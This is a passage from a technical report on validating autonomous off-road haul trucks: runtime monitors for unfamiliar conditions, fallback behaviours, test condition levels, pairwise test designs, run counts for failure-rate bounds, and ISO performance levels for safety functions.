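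False flags come in clusters, because a shadow that causes one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Requiring several flagged frames in a row therefore helps less than it would if frames were independent, in which case five consecutive false flags would occur about once every 94 hours.

### The cumulative-sum rule

A better approach is to add up evidence over time. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running score S:

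Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(εₜ) / f(εₜ)])

Here εₜ is the latest prediction error, f is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions, and g is the distribution expected after conditions change. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit b.

Suppose the error in a truck's predicted position averages 20 cm in familiar conditions and 30 cm in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in both. If the errors are roughly normal, a 20 cm error lowers S by 0.5, a 30 cm error raises it by 0.5, and a 40 cm error raises it by 1.5. If S starts at zero and the alarm threshold b is 4, eight consecutive 30 cm errors trigger the alarm. A single 40 cm error does not, and three 20 cm errors after it bring S back to zero. Raising b reduces false alarms but delays detection.

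In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025, revised 2026), Guo and Su tested the rule on software that forecasts how other road users will move. They altered recorded paths from a known moment, which made the forecasts worse, and counted the steps until the alarm. The average delay was 8.2 steps when the monitor had the exact distribution g, 9.1 when it had only the mean and variance, and 12.4 when it had neither. An off-road team facing conditions it has never recorded would usually lack this information too.

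Guo and Su's version also uses separate error distributions and alarm limits for easy and difficult traffic. In a test where each kind of traffic tended to persist, this cut the delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. A mine might need different limits for a graded haul road and a dumping area.

These delays are measured in steps, so their length in seconds depends on the step rate. At 10 steps a second, a delay of 12.4 steps lasts 1.2 seconds, during which a truck moving at 10 m/s travels 12 m. At two steps a second, the same delay lasts 6.2 seconds and the truck travels 62 m.

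The false-alarm figures are harder to interpret because they differ widely. In the test with persistent traffic, the improved version averaged about 2,200 steps between false alarms. The comparison of delays gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.035, which by the paper's definition means one every 29 steps. Different alarm limits may explain the gap. Even 2,200 steps is less than four minutes at 10 steps a second. False alarms that frequent might be acceptable for easing off the throttle but not for stopping a haul truck.

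### Slowing before soft ground

*Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (Naik, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each planned path against limits on sinkage and slope. The monitor predicts sinkage from ground pressure with Bekker's equation, described earlier. Since soil varies, it allows each soil value in the equation to be wrong by up to 20% and uses the deepest resulting sinkage.

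Soil values within that 20% margin can increase the calculated sinkage by about half. For a 0.3 m wide tyre pressing on loose sand at 50 kPa, the paper's standard soil values give a sinkage of about 15 cm, and the worst values within the margin give 23 cm.

When any ground within sensing range exceeds a limit, the vehicle slows to 2 m/s, even if its path avoids that ground. The monitor adds a buffer around the danger, based on the vehicle's turning radius, and asks for a new path if the current one crosses the buffer. The planner has this much time to respond:

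t = [d − (v − v_min)² / 2a] / v_min − τ

Here d is the distance to the buffer, v the current speed, v_min the 2 m/s limit, a the braking deceleration, and τ the computing and response delay. At 5 m/s, with d = 14 m, a = 3 m/s² and τ = 0.25 s, t is 6 s. If no new path arrives in time, the vehicle stops on the last ground that passed the check.

The formula works only if the brakes can achieve the assumed deceleration. One of the trucks that slid in British Columbia decelerated at only 0.45 m/s². At that rate, slowing from 5 to 2 m/s takes 23 m, so the vehicle would enter the buffer before it had slowed down.

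Naik and colleagues tested the monitor on ten simulated maps, each 100 m square. The table gives averages.

| Soil margin | Limit violations | Slowdowns and new paths | Distance (m) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 12 | 0 | 125 | 25.0 |
| ±5% | 5 | 2 | 130 | 27.6 |
| ±10% | 3 | 4 | 135 | 30.8 |
| ±20% | 1 | 9 | 148 | 39.5 |
| ±25% | 0 | 12 | 156 | 45.8 |
| ±30% | 0 | 15 | 165 | 52.3 |

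Eliminating the last violation made the trip take 83% longer than with no monitor. A mine operator could reasonably accept that delay near a known bog, but probably not on every haul.

The simulator also gave the monitor the soil type of every map cell. On a real vehicle, a neural network using camera images would probably have to supply it, so the check would no longer be independent of learned software. A 20% margin does not cover a wrong label, because the main stiffness value for field dirt in the paper's soil table is 3.6 times that for loose sand. No stop occurred in the random trials, so the team staged one as a demonstration. The only physical test was a static loading check on a bench.

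### Walking without the camera

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged robot to keep walking when its depth camera becomes unreliable. They first trained a controller in simulation with an accurate height map. They randomly hid the map on ordinary terrain so that the controller also learned to walk using only joint positions and body motion. They then trained a second controller to imitate the first using depth images.

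The second controller predicts the terrain features and the likely error in that prediction. A small network uses both, along with the robot's motion, to compute a reliability score. If the score falls below 0.5, a gate replaces the visual features with zeros and restores them only when the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the gate from switching rapidly.

In simulation with badly corrupted images, the robot crossed five kinds of ordinary terrain in 95–100% of attempts. It failed every time when its first controller had only been trained with the map. A version trained to work without the map, but with no gate or error prediction, succeeded in 73–96% of attempts, so training the fallback mattered more than adding the detector.

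The gate missed 3% of time steps with the kinds of corruption used in training and 24% with new kinds. Its score separated images with the new kinds of corruption from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but many still fell on the wrong side of the fixed limit. This is a good reason to report missed detections at the limit the vehicle will use.

With clean images, the gate closed wrongly in 0.4% of steps. The controller runs 50 times a second, so this averages one false alarm every five seconds. How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on how much the fallback disrupts the vehicle's work. This rate does little harm to a robot that keeps walking, but a truck that stopped each time would be useless.

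On the real robot, Wang and colleagues ran five trials for each combination of corruption, speed and terrain. Nearly all succeeded, but with strong motion blur on stairs the robot completed only three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. The fallback also can't handle wide gaps or high platforms, because the robot has to see the edge in advance, as a truck does when approaching a ditch.

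### Uncertainty maps on unfamiliar ground

A monitor can also mark uncertain ground on the map so that the planner avoids it. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (Singh, Aluckal and colleagues, 2026) trained three networks to predict where a four-legged robot's feet would land, using only data from flat ground and constant speeds. Each network makes 20 predictions with random parts of the network switched off, and the spread of all 60 predictions becomes a cost on the map. The networks also receive the commanded speed, so the same board can count as familiar at one speed and unfamiliar at another.

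Paths chosen this way had a 37% lower average error in predicted stability over ten simulated planning runs. This error measures how closely the predicted footholds matched the robot's actual stability, not how often the robot fell.

The real trials were less convincing than the simulated ones. In all nine simulated runs used to test detection, foot-position errors were larger on flagged ground than elsewhere. On real raised boards and ramps, they were larger in only three of nine runs, smaller in four and equal in two. Singh and colleagues also used the known number of terrain changes to decide how many stretches to flag, but a vehicle on new ground would not have that number.

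### Confident errors

Some errors produce no warning. In field tests by Jia and colleagues, an existing learned method called WayFASTER treated a log as passable and, in another test, drove into leaf-covered rocks. The tests included no detector for unfamiliar inputs, but an image-based one might well have failed to flag the rocks, since leaves over rocks look much like leaves over soil. A method based only on the shape of the ground was too cautious and also got stuck.

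Li and colleagues explain that a network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck. They argue that using larger models, combining several networks or training on unfamiliar images does not fix the underlying problem. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the training recordings contain only frozen tracks, every network may classify a thawed track as firm.

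A prediction can also look normal because the model has left out the danger. Seo and colleagues describe a driving simulation in which the model's training data never showed the car entering one forbidden area. When used to predict what would happen there, the model showed the car jumping to a safe place. A detector that checked only the predicted scene would have found nothing unusual, so their monitor checks whether the networks agree on the step from one scene to the next.

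Hodge and colleagues report that unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they are close to the training data, and that even 99% correct performance does not guarantee safety. At 10 frames a second, a 1% error rate amounts to 3,600 frames in a ten-hour shift. Whenever the controller fails during a run, testers should record whether the monitor raised an alarm and how long before the failure it did so.

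### When stopping is dangerous

PROOF's robot can keep walking, but many vehicles are designed to stop. None of the experiments above covers a heavy vehicle stopping on a slope, among other trucks or in extreme cold. The dangers described here follow from physics and the incident records.

Braking on a slippery ramp can start a slide. Even if the truck stops, it may slide backwards when it tries to climb again, as one did in British Columbia. Slowing gently and continuing to level ground may be safer.

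A moving vehicle can sometimes cross a short patch of soft ground that would trap it if it stopped. By the time a slip check triggers, the wheels are already in the mud. Reversing along the vehicle's own tracks may be the best option if the ground on the way in was firm and nobody is behind.

On a haul road, a stopped truck becomes an obstacle. If the truck behind is moving at 10 m/s and can detect the stopped one only 20 m ahead through dust, it would not stop in time. With a one-second response delay and a friction coefficient of 0.3, it would need about 27 m. The same dust cloud may also trigger the monitors on several trucks at once.

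At −40 °C, a stopped vehicle protects its occupants only while its heating works. As the vehicle cools, the oil thickens and the battery weakens, so a precautionary stop can end in a breakdown. Driving slowly to a heated building with a half-frosted camera might be less risky than stopping.

Driving slowly has its own problems. Two of the planners in Mississippi State University's simulations hit an obstacle far more often at low speed.

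| Fallback | Where it suits | Where it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Poor visibility, rough ground | Faster traffic behind; a planner untested at low speed |
| Stop | Firm, level ground away from traffic | Ramps, mud, haul roads, extreme cold |
| Reverse along own tracks | Soft ground with a firm way in | People or vehicles behind |
| Drive without the suspect sensor | Other sensors cover the route | Hazards only that sensor could detect |
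| Hand over to a person | Enough time and a clear view | Ice, a weak radio link, a sudden fault |

The right fallback depends on slope, soil, traffic and temperature, and some of that information may come from the sensor the monitor has just rejected. A mine could reduce reliance on that sensor by marking safe stopping places on the map, close enough together for a truck to reach one by odometry alone. The brakes and circuits that carry out the fallback also have to work, and machinery standards grade their reliability by performance level. Testers should trigger the monitor on a ramp, in mud and in traffic, because a fallback that works on a flat test field may fail in all three.

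## Which test conditions to include, and how many runs

An off-road vehicle can face thousands of combinations of dust, darkness, cold and bad ground, but a field team may manage only about 24 runs a day. Six groups of conditions account for most of the sensor faults and incidents described so far: satellite positioning, airborne particles, light, temperature, ground, and dirt or damage on the sensors. The table lists a suggested baseline and three harder levels for each group. The levels are based on those measurements and incidents, not on a standard.

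| Group | Baseline | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Normal | 60 s outage | False position moving sideways at 0.1 m/s | Heading 2° wrong at start-up |
| Dust (one-way transmittance over 10 m) | Over 95% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Light | Over 2,000 lux | Sun ahead, less than 10° above the horizon | 10 lux | Below 0.1 lux |
| Air temperature | 20 °C | 0 °C | −20 °C | −40 °C |
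| Ground | Firm and level | Firm, 7° downhill | Ruts 20 cm deep | Loose sand, about 30% wheel slip |
| Sensors | Clean | Film passing 70% of light one way | 30° of the forward view blocked | Lidar off |

### Why these levels

The positioning levels depend on how much room the truck has. Suppose an 8 m wide truck drives in a 12 m lane and needs 0.5 m on each side for ordinary steering error, which leaves 1.5 m to spare on each side. In an outage, odometry that drifts sideways by 1% of the distance travelled uses up this room after 150 m. The false position uses it up after 15 seconds, and the wrong heading after 43 m. Each fault therefore lasts long enough for a truck that doesn't detect it to leave its lane.

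At dust transmittances of 80%, 50% and 10%, a lidar pulse keeps 64%, 25% and 1% of its light over the round trip through the cloud. Judging by the lidar measurements of Phillips and colleagues, 80% transmittance should be nearly harmless, and 10% should be close to the sensor's limit.

Weather instruments usually report visibility instead of transmittance. BSI's *PAS 1883* (2020), a British specification for describing where automated road vehicles may drive, uses the meteorological optical range, the distance over which air reduces a beam of lamplight to 5%. If a path of length L has transmittance T, the range is:

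MOR = L · ln(0.05) / ln(T)

The three dust levels correspond to ranges of about 134, 43 and 13 m. Lamplight is visible light, but most lidars use infrared, so measuring at the lidar's own wavelength is better if the team can do it.

The specification's weather classes are too broad for choosing test levels, since "heavy snow" covers every visibility below 500 m. A site with fog or snow could replace the dust levels with visibilities of 500, 140 and 40 m. In the fog simulations described earlier, 140 m was roughly the limit for a dark target and 40 m for a bright one.

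Light level belongs among the test conditions, partly because operation at night is often permitted even when the training data includes no night driving. *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025) tested an off-road stack in simulation at different times of day. No evening or night case met all the requirements, mainly because of perception problems, and the paper suggests limiting the vehicle to mornings and afternoons. BSI counts anything below 1 lux as night, which includes the light of a full moon at roughly 0.1–0.3 lux. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a stricter limit of 0.1 lux in its *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*. Low sun needs its own level because it dazzles cameras even when there is plenty of light.

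The two colder levels roughly match the coldest visit in the FoMo recordings and the coldest work that companies describe. The 0 °C level covers thawing ground and wet snow that sticks to sensors. Testers need to state how long the vehicle stood at each temperature, because a large tank of hydraulic oil takes many hours to cool.

The ramp has the same slope as the one on which a truck lost traction in Western Australia in 2017. The sand level specifies slip because the same sand can trap one truck and let another through. At two of the three sensor levels, the lidar still works but badly, which is probably harder for a controller to handle than losing it completely.

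### Writing down the operating domain

Standards help more with describing conditions than with testing them. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to specify an operating domain for an automated road vehicle, and BSI's *PAS 1883* (2025) is now a guide to using it. ASAM's *OpenODD* provides a format that software can read. The public draft of the ISO standard (ISO, 2022) excludes basic test procedures, so a developer can follow it fully and still have to choose the level of each condition and the number of runs.

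The draft usefully recommends tests that cover driving inside the operating domain, crossing its boundary, and trying to start outside it. If a mine sets the minimum transmittance at 30%, the truck should work at 50%, slow down or stop as dust lowers transmittance below 30%, and not start a journey at 10%.

Limits can also depend on one another. The draft's example lets a vehicle drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A mine could set similar conditional limits for dust or a wet ramp, but each one adds a boundary to test.

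These documents are written for roads, and Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, argue that they do not suit farm machines. They draw on mining and military practice to fill the gaps. PR-5A, a mining industry requirement, describes dust, lighting and terrain, and includes storyboards of situations such as a person walking into a machine's path. NATO's AMSP-06 model covers soil strength, moisture, slope and snow, and estimates the probability that a particular vehicle will cross the terrain.

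Felske and colleagues also explain that an OpenODD definition can be restrictive, forbidding any condition the developer leaves out, or permissive, allowing it. If a developer forgets to mention dust in a permissive definition, the truck is allowed to drive in any amount of it, so restrictive definitions seem much safer for a learned controller.

### Conditions that change during a run

Several of the worst incidents happened while conditions were changing. For example, rain arrived before anyone lowered the speed limit, or a radio link returned and a truck set off. A controller may also carry old maps, camera settings and position estimates into new conditions, so passing a test in steady dust does not show that it can drive safely into a dust cloud.

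| Change | Set-up | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Entering dust | Clear air to 10% transmittance within 20 m, at 10 m/s | False obstacles; where the truck stops |
| Sunrise | From below 0.1 lux to over 2,000 lux, facing the sun | Missed obstacles; wrong surface labels |
| Positioning lost and regained | 60 s outage, then a normal signal | Sideways movement when the signal returns |
| Cold start | A night at −40 °C, then driving within 10 minutes | Heading drift; steering delay; voltage |
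| Thaw | Same track and load, frozen at dawn and soft by afternoon | Change of speed or route before the wheels sink |
| Road becoming wet | A water cart wets a 7° ramp during the run | Time until the truck slows |

Regaining a signal can be more dangerous than losing it. After 60 seconds at 10 m/s, odometry with 1% drift is off by 6 m. When the signal returns, the estimated position jumps 6 m, and a controller that corrects for this at once will swerve. It should correct gradually, or stop first if it has already left its lane.

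Sunrise takes most of an hour, so a check for sudden jumps will miss it. The thaw test needs two runs, one at dawn and one in the afternoon, with a cone test of the soil before each. If the ground supports the truck only at dawn, a controller that drives the same way both times has failed, even if its dawn run went well.

The wet ramp appears only in this table and is not combined with the dust levels because little dust rises from a wet road.

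### What counts as a pass

A truck may reach its destination without hitting anything and still have driven too fast to pass the test. In the earlier example of uniform dust, the lidar can detect a dark surface only 17 m ahead. With a one-second response delay and a friction coefficient of 0.3, a truck can stop within that distance only at 7.5 m/s or less. A truck that crossed this dust at 10 m/s on an empty road should therefore fail, because it could not have stopped in time for a dark obstacle.

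| Measure | Suggested limit |
|---|---|
| Collisions | None |
| Interventions | None to prevent harm; log the reason for all others |
| Highest speed | Always able to stop within the distance at which it can detect a dark obstacle |
| Average speed | At least 70% of a skilled driver's in the same conditions |
| Position error | Less than the spare lane width, by an independent measurement |
| Detection | Alarm early enough for the truck to respond within its spare width or stopping distance |
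| Fallback | Ends in its lane, clear of traffic and able to restart |
| Needless stops | No more than 1 in 50 baseline runs |

The 70% and 1 in 50 figures are matters of judgement, and a mine might choose differently. They keep a truck from passing every safety test by crawling or refusing to move. They are best reported separately from the safety limits, because a needless stop on a level road reduces production, while a missed ditch can wreck the truck.

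Before each run, the developer should state whether the truck ought to finish, slow down or stop. Otherwise the developer could easily describe any result afterwards as the intended one. A dangerous restart after a stop also counts as a failure.

Testers also need a rule for discarding runs. If the dust is too thin, they can discard the run and repeat it, but they should make that decision from the transmittance reading before they look at how the truck performed.

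### Sixteen conditions out of 1,024

A team can't change the air temperature between runs, so it makes sense to repeat a test set in different seasons and vary the other five groups within it. Five factors at four levels give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At 24 runs a day, driving each once would take about 43 days.

Pairwise testing selects combinations so that every level of each factor occurs with every level of every other factor. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 in total. One run covers 10 of them, so 16 runs can cover all 160 if none repeats. Sloane, in *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays*, lists a design that does this. Applied to the levels above, such a design gives these conditions:

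| No. | Positioning | Dust | Light | Ground | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Clear | Day | Firm | Clean |
| 2 | Normal | 80% | Low sun | Ruts | Lidar off |
| 3 | Normal | 50% | 10 lux | Sand | Film |
| 4 | Normal | 10% | Dark | Ramp | Part blocked |
| 5 | Outage | Clear | Low sun | Ramp | Film |
| 6 | Outage | 80% | Day | Sand | Part blocked |
| 7 | Outage | 50% | Dark | Ruts | Clean |
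| 8 | Outage | 10% | 10 lux | Firm | Lidar off |
| 9 | False drift | Clear | 10 lux | Ruts | Part blocked |
| 10 | False drift | 80% | Dark | Firm | Film |
| 11 | False drift | 50% | Day | Ramp | Lidar off |
| 12 | False drift | 10% | Low sun | Sand | Clean |
| 13 | Wrong heading | Clear | Dark | Sand | Lidar off |
| 14 | Wrong heading | 80% | 10 lux | Ramp | Clean |
| 15 | Wrong heading | 50% | Low sun | Firm | Part blocked |
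| 16 | Wrong heading | 10% | Day | Ruts | Film |

Changing one factor at a time would also take 16 conditions, the baseline and 15 single changes. It would cover only 70 of the 160 pairs and would never combine two faults. In driving simulations, combined changes have had effects that the single changes did not predict.

Summary scores can hide this difference. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, uses a weighted sum of a score for single levels and a score for pairs. With equal weights, the one-at-a-time set would score 72% (100% for levels and 44% for pairs), which seems acceptable even though the set has no double faults. Reporting the two scores separately would avoid the problem.

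The 16 conditions still miss 480 of the 640 three-way combinations. For example, no condition combines an outage, 10% dust and darkness. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 64 conditions. A team that expects a particular combination to be dangerous should add it to the test set.

One fault can also hide another. In condition 8, the truck may stop for the dust before the outage has any effect, and testers would then count the pair as covered without having tested it. They should check the logs to confirm that both faults had time to affect the truck. When a truck fails under several faults at once, testers can return one factor at a time to its baseline, preferably in simulation, to find which ones contributed to the failure.

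Some combinations of test conditions can't happen. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing road-driving software, lets testers exclude these and then picks the scenarios that add the most new combinations. Testing for a mine with both snow and dust would need a similar method, since a fixed test design would include a dust cloud over deep snow.

### Fifty clean runs, or three hundred

If a vehicle fails a share p of its runs in some condition, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

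p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A vehicle that completes all 50 runs may therefore still have a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The next table shows how much testing time it takes to lower that bound, assuming 20 minutes per run, including the reset, and an eight-hour working day.

| Runs per condition, no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Runs for 16 conditions | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 160 | 7 |
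| 50 | 5.8% | 800 | 33 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,600 | 67 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4,800 | 200 |

Even 1% is a high failure rate for regular work. At that rate, a truck that drove through thick dust 40 times a day would fail every two or three days. Field runs can reveal a poor controller, but they can't establish the very low failure rates that people expect of heavy machinery.

The bound requires independent runs, but runs on the same afternoon in the same dust are correlated. Suppose a team does ten runs on each of five days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction divides the 50 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.3, which leaves the equivalent of about 14 independent runs and a bound of roughly 20%. Two runs a day over 25 days would give much stronger evidence for the same amount of driving, though waiting for the right weather might make that impractical.

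A rule that allows no failures can also reject good vehicles. A vehicle that fails in 0.1% of runs has only a 45% chance of completing 800 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure in 80 runs gives the same 5.8% upper bound on the failure rate as allowing none in 50, and is less likely to reject a good vehicle for one chance failure. But the team has to choose the rule in advance. If it plans 50 runs and adds 30 only when a failure occurs, the chance of passing a vehicle with a true failure rate of 5.8% rises from 5% to 7.6%.

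The number of runs needed to compare two controllers has to be worked out separately. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot arms, puts the uncertainty of a success rate near 50% at about ±30 percentage points after 10 runs and ±10 after 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives an example in which two controllers differ by 18 points after 20 runs each, but there is still an over 10% chance that the lower-scoring one is better. Many of the field comparisons described earlier used fewer than 20 runs per controller.

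### Dividing the work

Recorded data, simulation, climate chambers and field sites each suit a different part of the set.

| Where | What to test there | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Dust, film and false positions; alarms and false alarms | Every recording at every level |
| Simulation | All 1,024 combinations | 30 runs each, or 30,720 |
| Climate chamber | Cold starts, frost, battery, steering delay | 10 starts each at 0, −20 and −40 °C |
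| Field | The 16 conditions and six transitions | About 770 runs |

The simulation total is slightly below the 32,400 runs in Mississippi State University's study, so a team with a fast simulator needs to limit itself to covering pairs of conditions only in field tests. *Verti-Arena* (2025) describes an indoor test bed for repeatable, small-scale ground tests. It is 8 m square, with rearrangeable terrain and cameras that track the vehicle precisely. This suits early work on ruts and slopes, but an arena this small can't show how a loaded haul truck sinks.

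In the field, the team could begin with 10 runs in each of the 16 conditions. A vehicle that fails 20% of the time in a condition has an 89% chance of failing at least once in 10 runs. The team could then raise the six conditions most relevant to the site to 50 runs each, and the most common of these to 300. That makes 650 runs. Adding 20 for each transition brings the total to 770, which would take about 32 days. The cold starts and the thaw would take longer, because each needs a cold night.

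If the controller changes during this programme, the count of runs restarts from zero, at least for the conditions the change could affect. Retraining the network may affect all of them.

Pairing real runs with simulated ones can reduce the field work a little. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run the same situations in both and use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulated results. They also calculate bounds that allow for the uncertainty in the correction. For example, if a truck succeeds in 85% of its real runs and 95% of the matching simulated ones, the correction is −10 points. If it succeeds in 92% of 1,000 further simulated runs, the estimate for the real truck is 82%.

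In tests on robot arms, this method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, which would be 10–12 runs out of 50. It gives no reduction when the simulator does not predict which runs will fail. In the gravel trials at Mississippi State, the simulated vehicle never failed, so the method would not have helped.

### What others publish

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has probably done more weather testing than any off-road developer. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a process of studying the conditions, designing a general solution, validating it and then expanding gradually. By then Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It used closed courses to test extreme events such as losing grip on ice, and simulation to test rare ones.

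A mine could sensibly copy the division between road, closed course and simulation. But Waymo gives no weather levels, run counts or pass limits, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is. It also says its AI learned from the snowy miles, which makes them weak evidence about snow the system has not seen. Smart Cities Dive quotes a spokesperson as saying the company would pause in snowfall for the immediate future. That is reasonable until validation is complete, and a mine could do the same.

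An earlier post by Waymo (2022) explains how its cars classify weather from raindrops on the sensor windows and how the company combines the cars' data with readings from dedicated visibility sensors. Off-road testers could score dust detection similarly, using a transmissometer beside the road.

NIST publishes far more detail about its tests for response robots, which mostly work under remote control in places such as collapsed buildings. A robot passes if it completes 10 repetitions out of 10. If it fails one, it continues, and passes with at most 1 failure in 20 repetitions or 3 in 30. The stated aim is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time would pass this sequence about 20% of the time, which is consistent with that aim. The rule would be far too lenient for a haul truck, but testers could build a stricter sequence in the same way.

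Some of the other rules also work well for learned navigation controllers. Testers record the percentage of time an operator interacts with an autonomous robot, and log every repair and reset. If a developer skips a test that the buyer considers critical, the buyer should count that test as failed. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) has robots repeat individual tests before they attempt combinations, which makes failures easier to explain.

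The guide also lets developers repeat a test as often as they like and keep failed trials private. This encourages them to try hard tests, but it weakens the results as safety evidence. A robot at the 80% limit has roughly an even chance of passing at least one of five trials. For a safety case, the developer should report every attempt.

Regulators have not set run counts that off-road developers could use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for driverless road vehicles on 24 June 2026, built around a safety case and a common validation method. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with fixed pass limits.

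### Broad coverage and directed search

Most of the evidence for testing combinations of conditions comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which pairwise tests could identify between 50% and 97% of faults, so testing pairs is a good start but can miss many faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all the failures it studied involved six factors or fewer, and concludes that covering all four-way to six-way combinations can be almost as good as testing everything.

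This may apply less well to a learned controller. If a conventional program has a rule that fails when two settings are combined, any test with both settings will reveal it. But a network's output can change between two test levels. For example, it might work at 80% and 50% transmittance but fail at 63%, where dust has begun to reflect light but is still too thin to trigger the monitor. Testing every combination of the four chosen levels would still miss this failure.

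A directed search looks for such points. The software runs a simulated test, measures how close the vehicle came to a collision, changes the dust or the sun angle slightly, and keeps the changes that bring the vehicle closer to one. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses a covering set for factors with discrete levels and a directed search for factors that vary continuously.

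When a controller passes at one level and fails at the next, the team can locate the change by testing the midpoint and repeating this in whichever half contains the change. For example, if the controller passes at 80% transmittance and fails at 50%, halving the gap five times locates the change to within one percentage point. This assumes that there is only one change between the two levels and that the team repeats each test enough to average out chance.

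The coverage runs should supply the failure rates, and the search should supply new conditions to add to the set. If a search finds 20 crashes in 100 runs, the controller does not necessarily crash 20% of the time, because the search favors conditions likely to cause crashes. Finding no crashes is also hard to interpret, since the search may have been poor. A search that exploits errors in the simulator will also find crashes that could never happen in reality, so the team should try to reproduce the important ones on a real vehicle or in a replay.

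### Conditions to keep from the developer

NIST writes that its standard tests are "not intended to surprise anybody". This predictability makes results from different sites comparable and gives developers clear targets. But a developer who knows that the test uses 50% dust on a particular ramp can train a learned controller on recordings of those conditions. The controller will then pass, and the result will show little about how it performs in other dust or on other ramps.

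This can happen without developers intending to cheat, because they normally retrain on data from places where their vehicles failed. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A controller with a failure rate at the 5.8% limit has a 5% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. If a developer submits ten equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

The developer still needs to know the operating domain and the pass limits, since nobody can design for secret requirements. An independent tester could withhold the exact levels (35% transmittance instead of 50%, say), the route, the order of the runs and when each fault begins. The tester should also include at least one kind of disturbance that the developer has not prepared for, such as smoke or wet snow on the lens. In that test, the truck must detect that something is wrong and reach a safe state, but it does not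 have to finish the run.

The people who score the runs can also be kept from knowing which controller is being tested, since expectations can affect the results. For example, a safety driver who believes the new version is better may wait a little longer before stepping in. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a robotics team that uses blind evaluation, with 50 real and 200 simulated runs per task and condition, in random order.

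A withheld condition works only once. After the developer has seen the logs, it becomes a known test, which is still useful for checking that later versions have not become worse. The tester then needs a new withheld condition for the next version, so it is worth recording more routes and dust levels than the first round requires.

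## How conventional heavy vehicles are shown to be safe

Manufacturers use analysis to show that a heavy truck's brakes are reliable enough, because test drives alone would take too long. To be 95% confident that a safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years on one truck. In the analysis, manufacturers list what could go wrong, decide how reliable each protective function has to be, and calculate its reliability from the failure rates of its parts. They also test the parts in cold, dust and vibration, and the brakes and steering on a whole vehicle. They rely on a trained driver and site rules to control the remaining risks.

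A driverless truck under rule-based control lacks the driver on whom this safety argument partly relies. Its supplier still follows most of the same steps and must provide the same kind of proof for added functions, such as a remote stop.

### From a hazard to a performance level

Suppose a driver is taking a loaded haul truck down a ramp when the main brake fails. During design, engineers record this hazard, its possible causes and who could be hurt, then choose a protective measure, such as a secondary brake on a separate circuit. They might require this brake to stop a fully loaded truck within a stated distance on a stated slope. This approach assumes that engineers can foresee the hazards and write a requirement for each. The assumption is reasonable for a brake, which has a single, measurable function.

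Three international standards cover the control systems behind such functions.

| Standard | Coverage | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety controls on machinery in general | 2023 |
| ISO 19014 | The same approach for earth-moving machines, including dump trucks | Part 1 from 2018, under revision |
| ISO 17757 | Extra requirements for machines that drive themselves | 2019, confirmed in 2024 |

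ISO 13849 grades each safety function by performance level, from a to e, and each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone when it is needed, so a fault that applies the brakes unprompted usually doesn't count. The last column applies the bands to a fleet of 100 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
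|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 6 to 60 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 to 6 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 to 0.06 |

At the least reliable end of level d, the fleet would have a truck lose the function about once every 20 months. Someone would be hurt only if that truck needed the function before anyone found the fault.

Engineers choose the required level by judging how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it.

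| Injury | Exposure | Level if avoidable | Level if hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious or fatal | Rare or short | c | d |
| Serious or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

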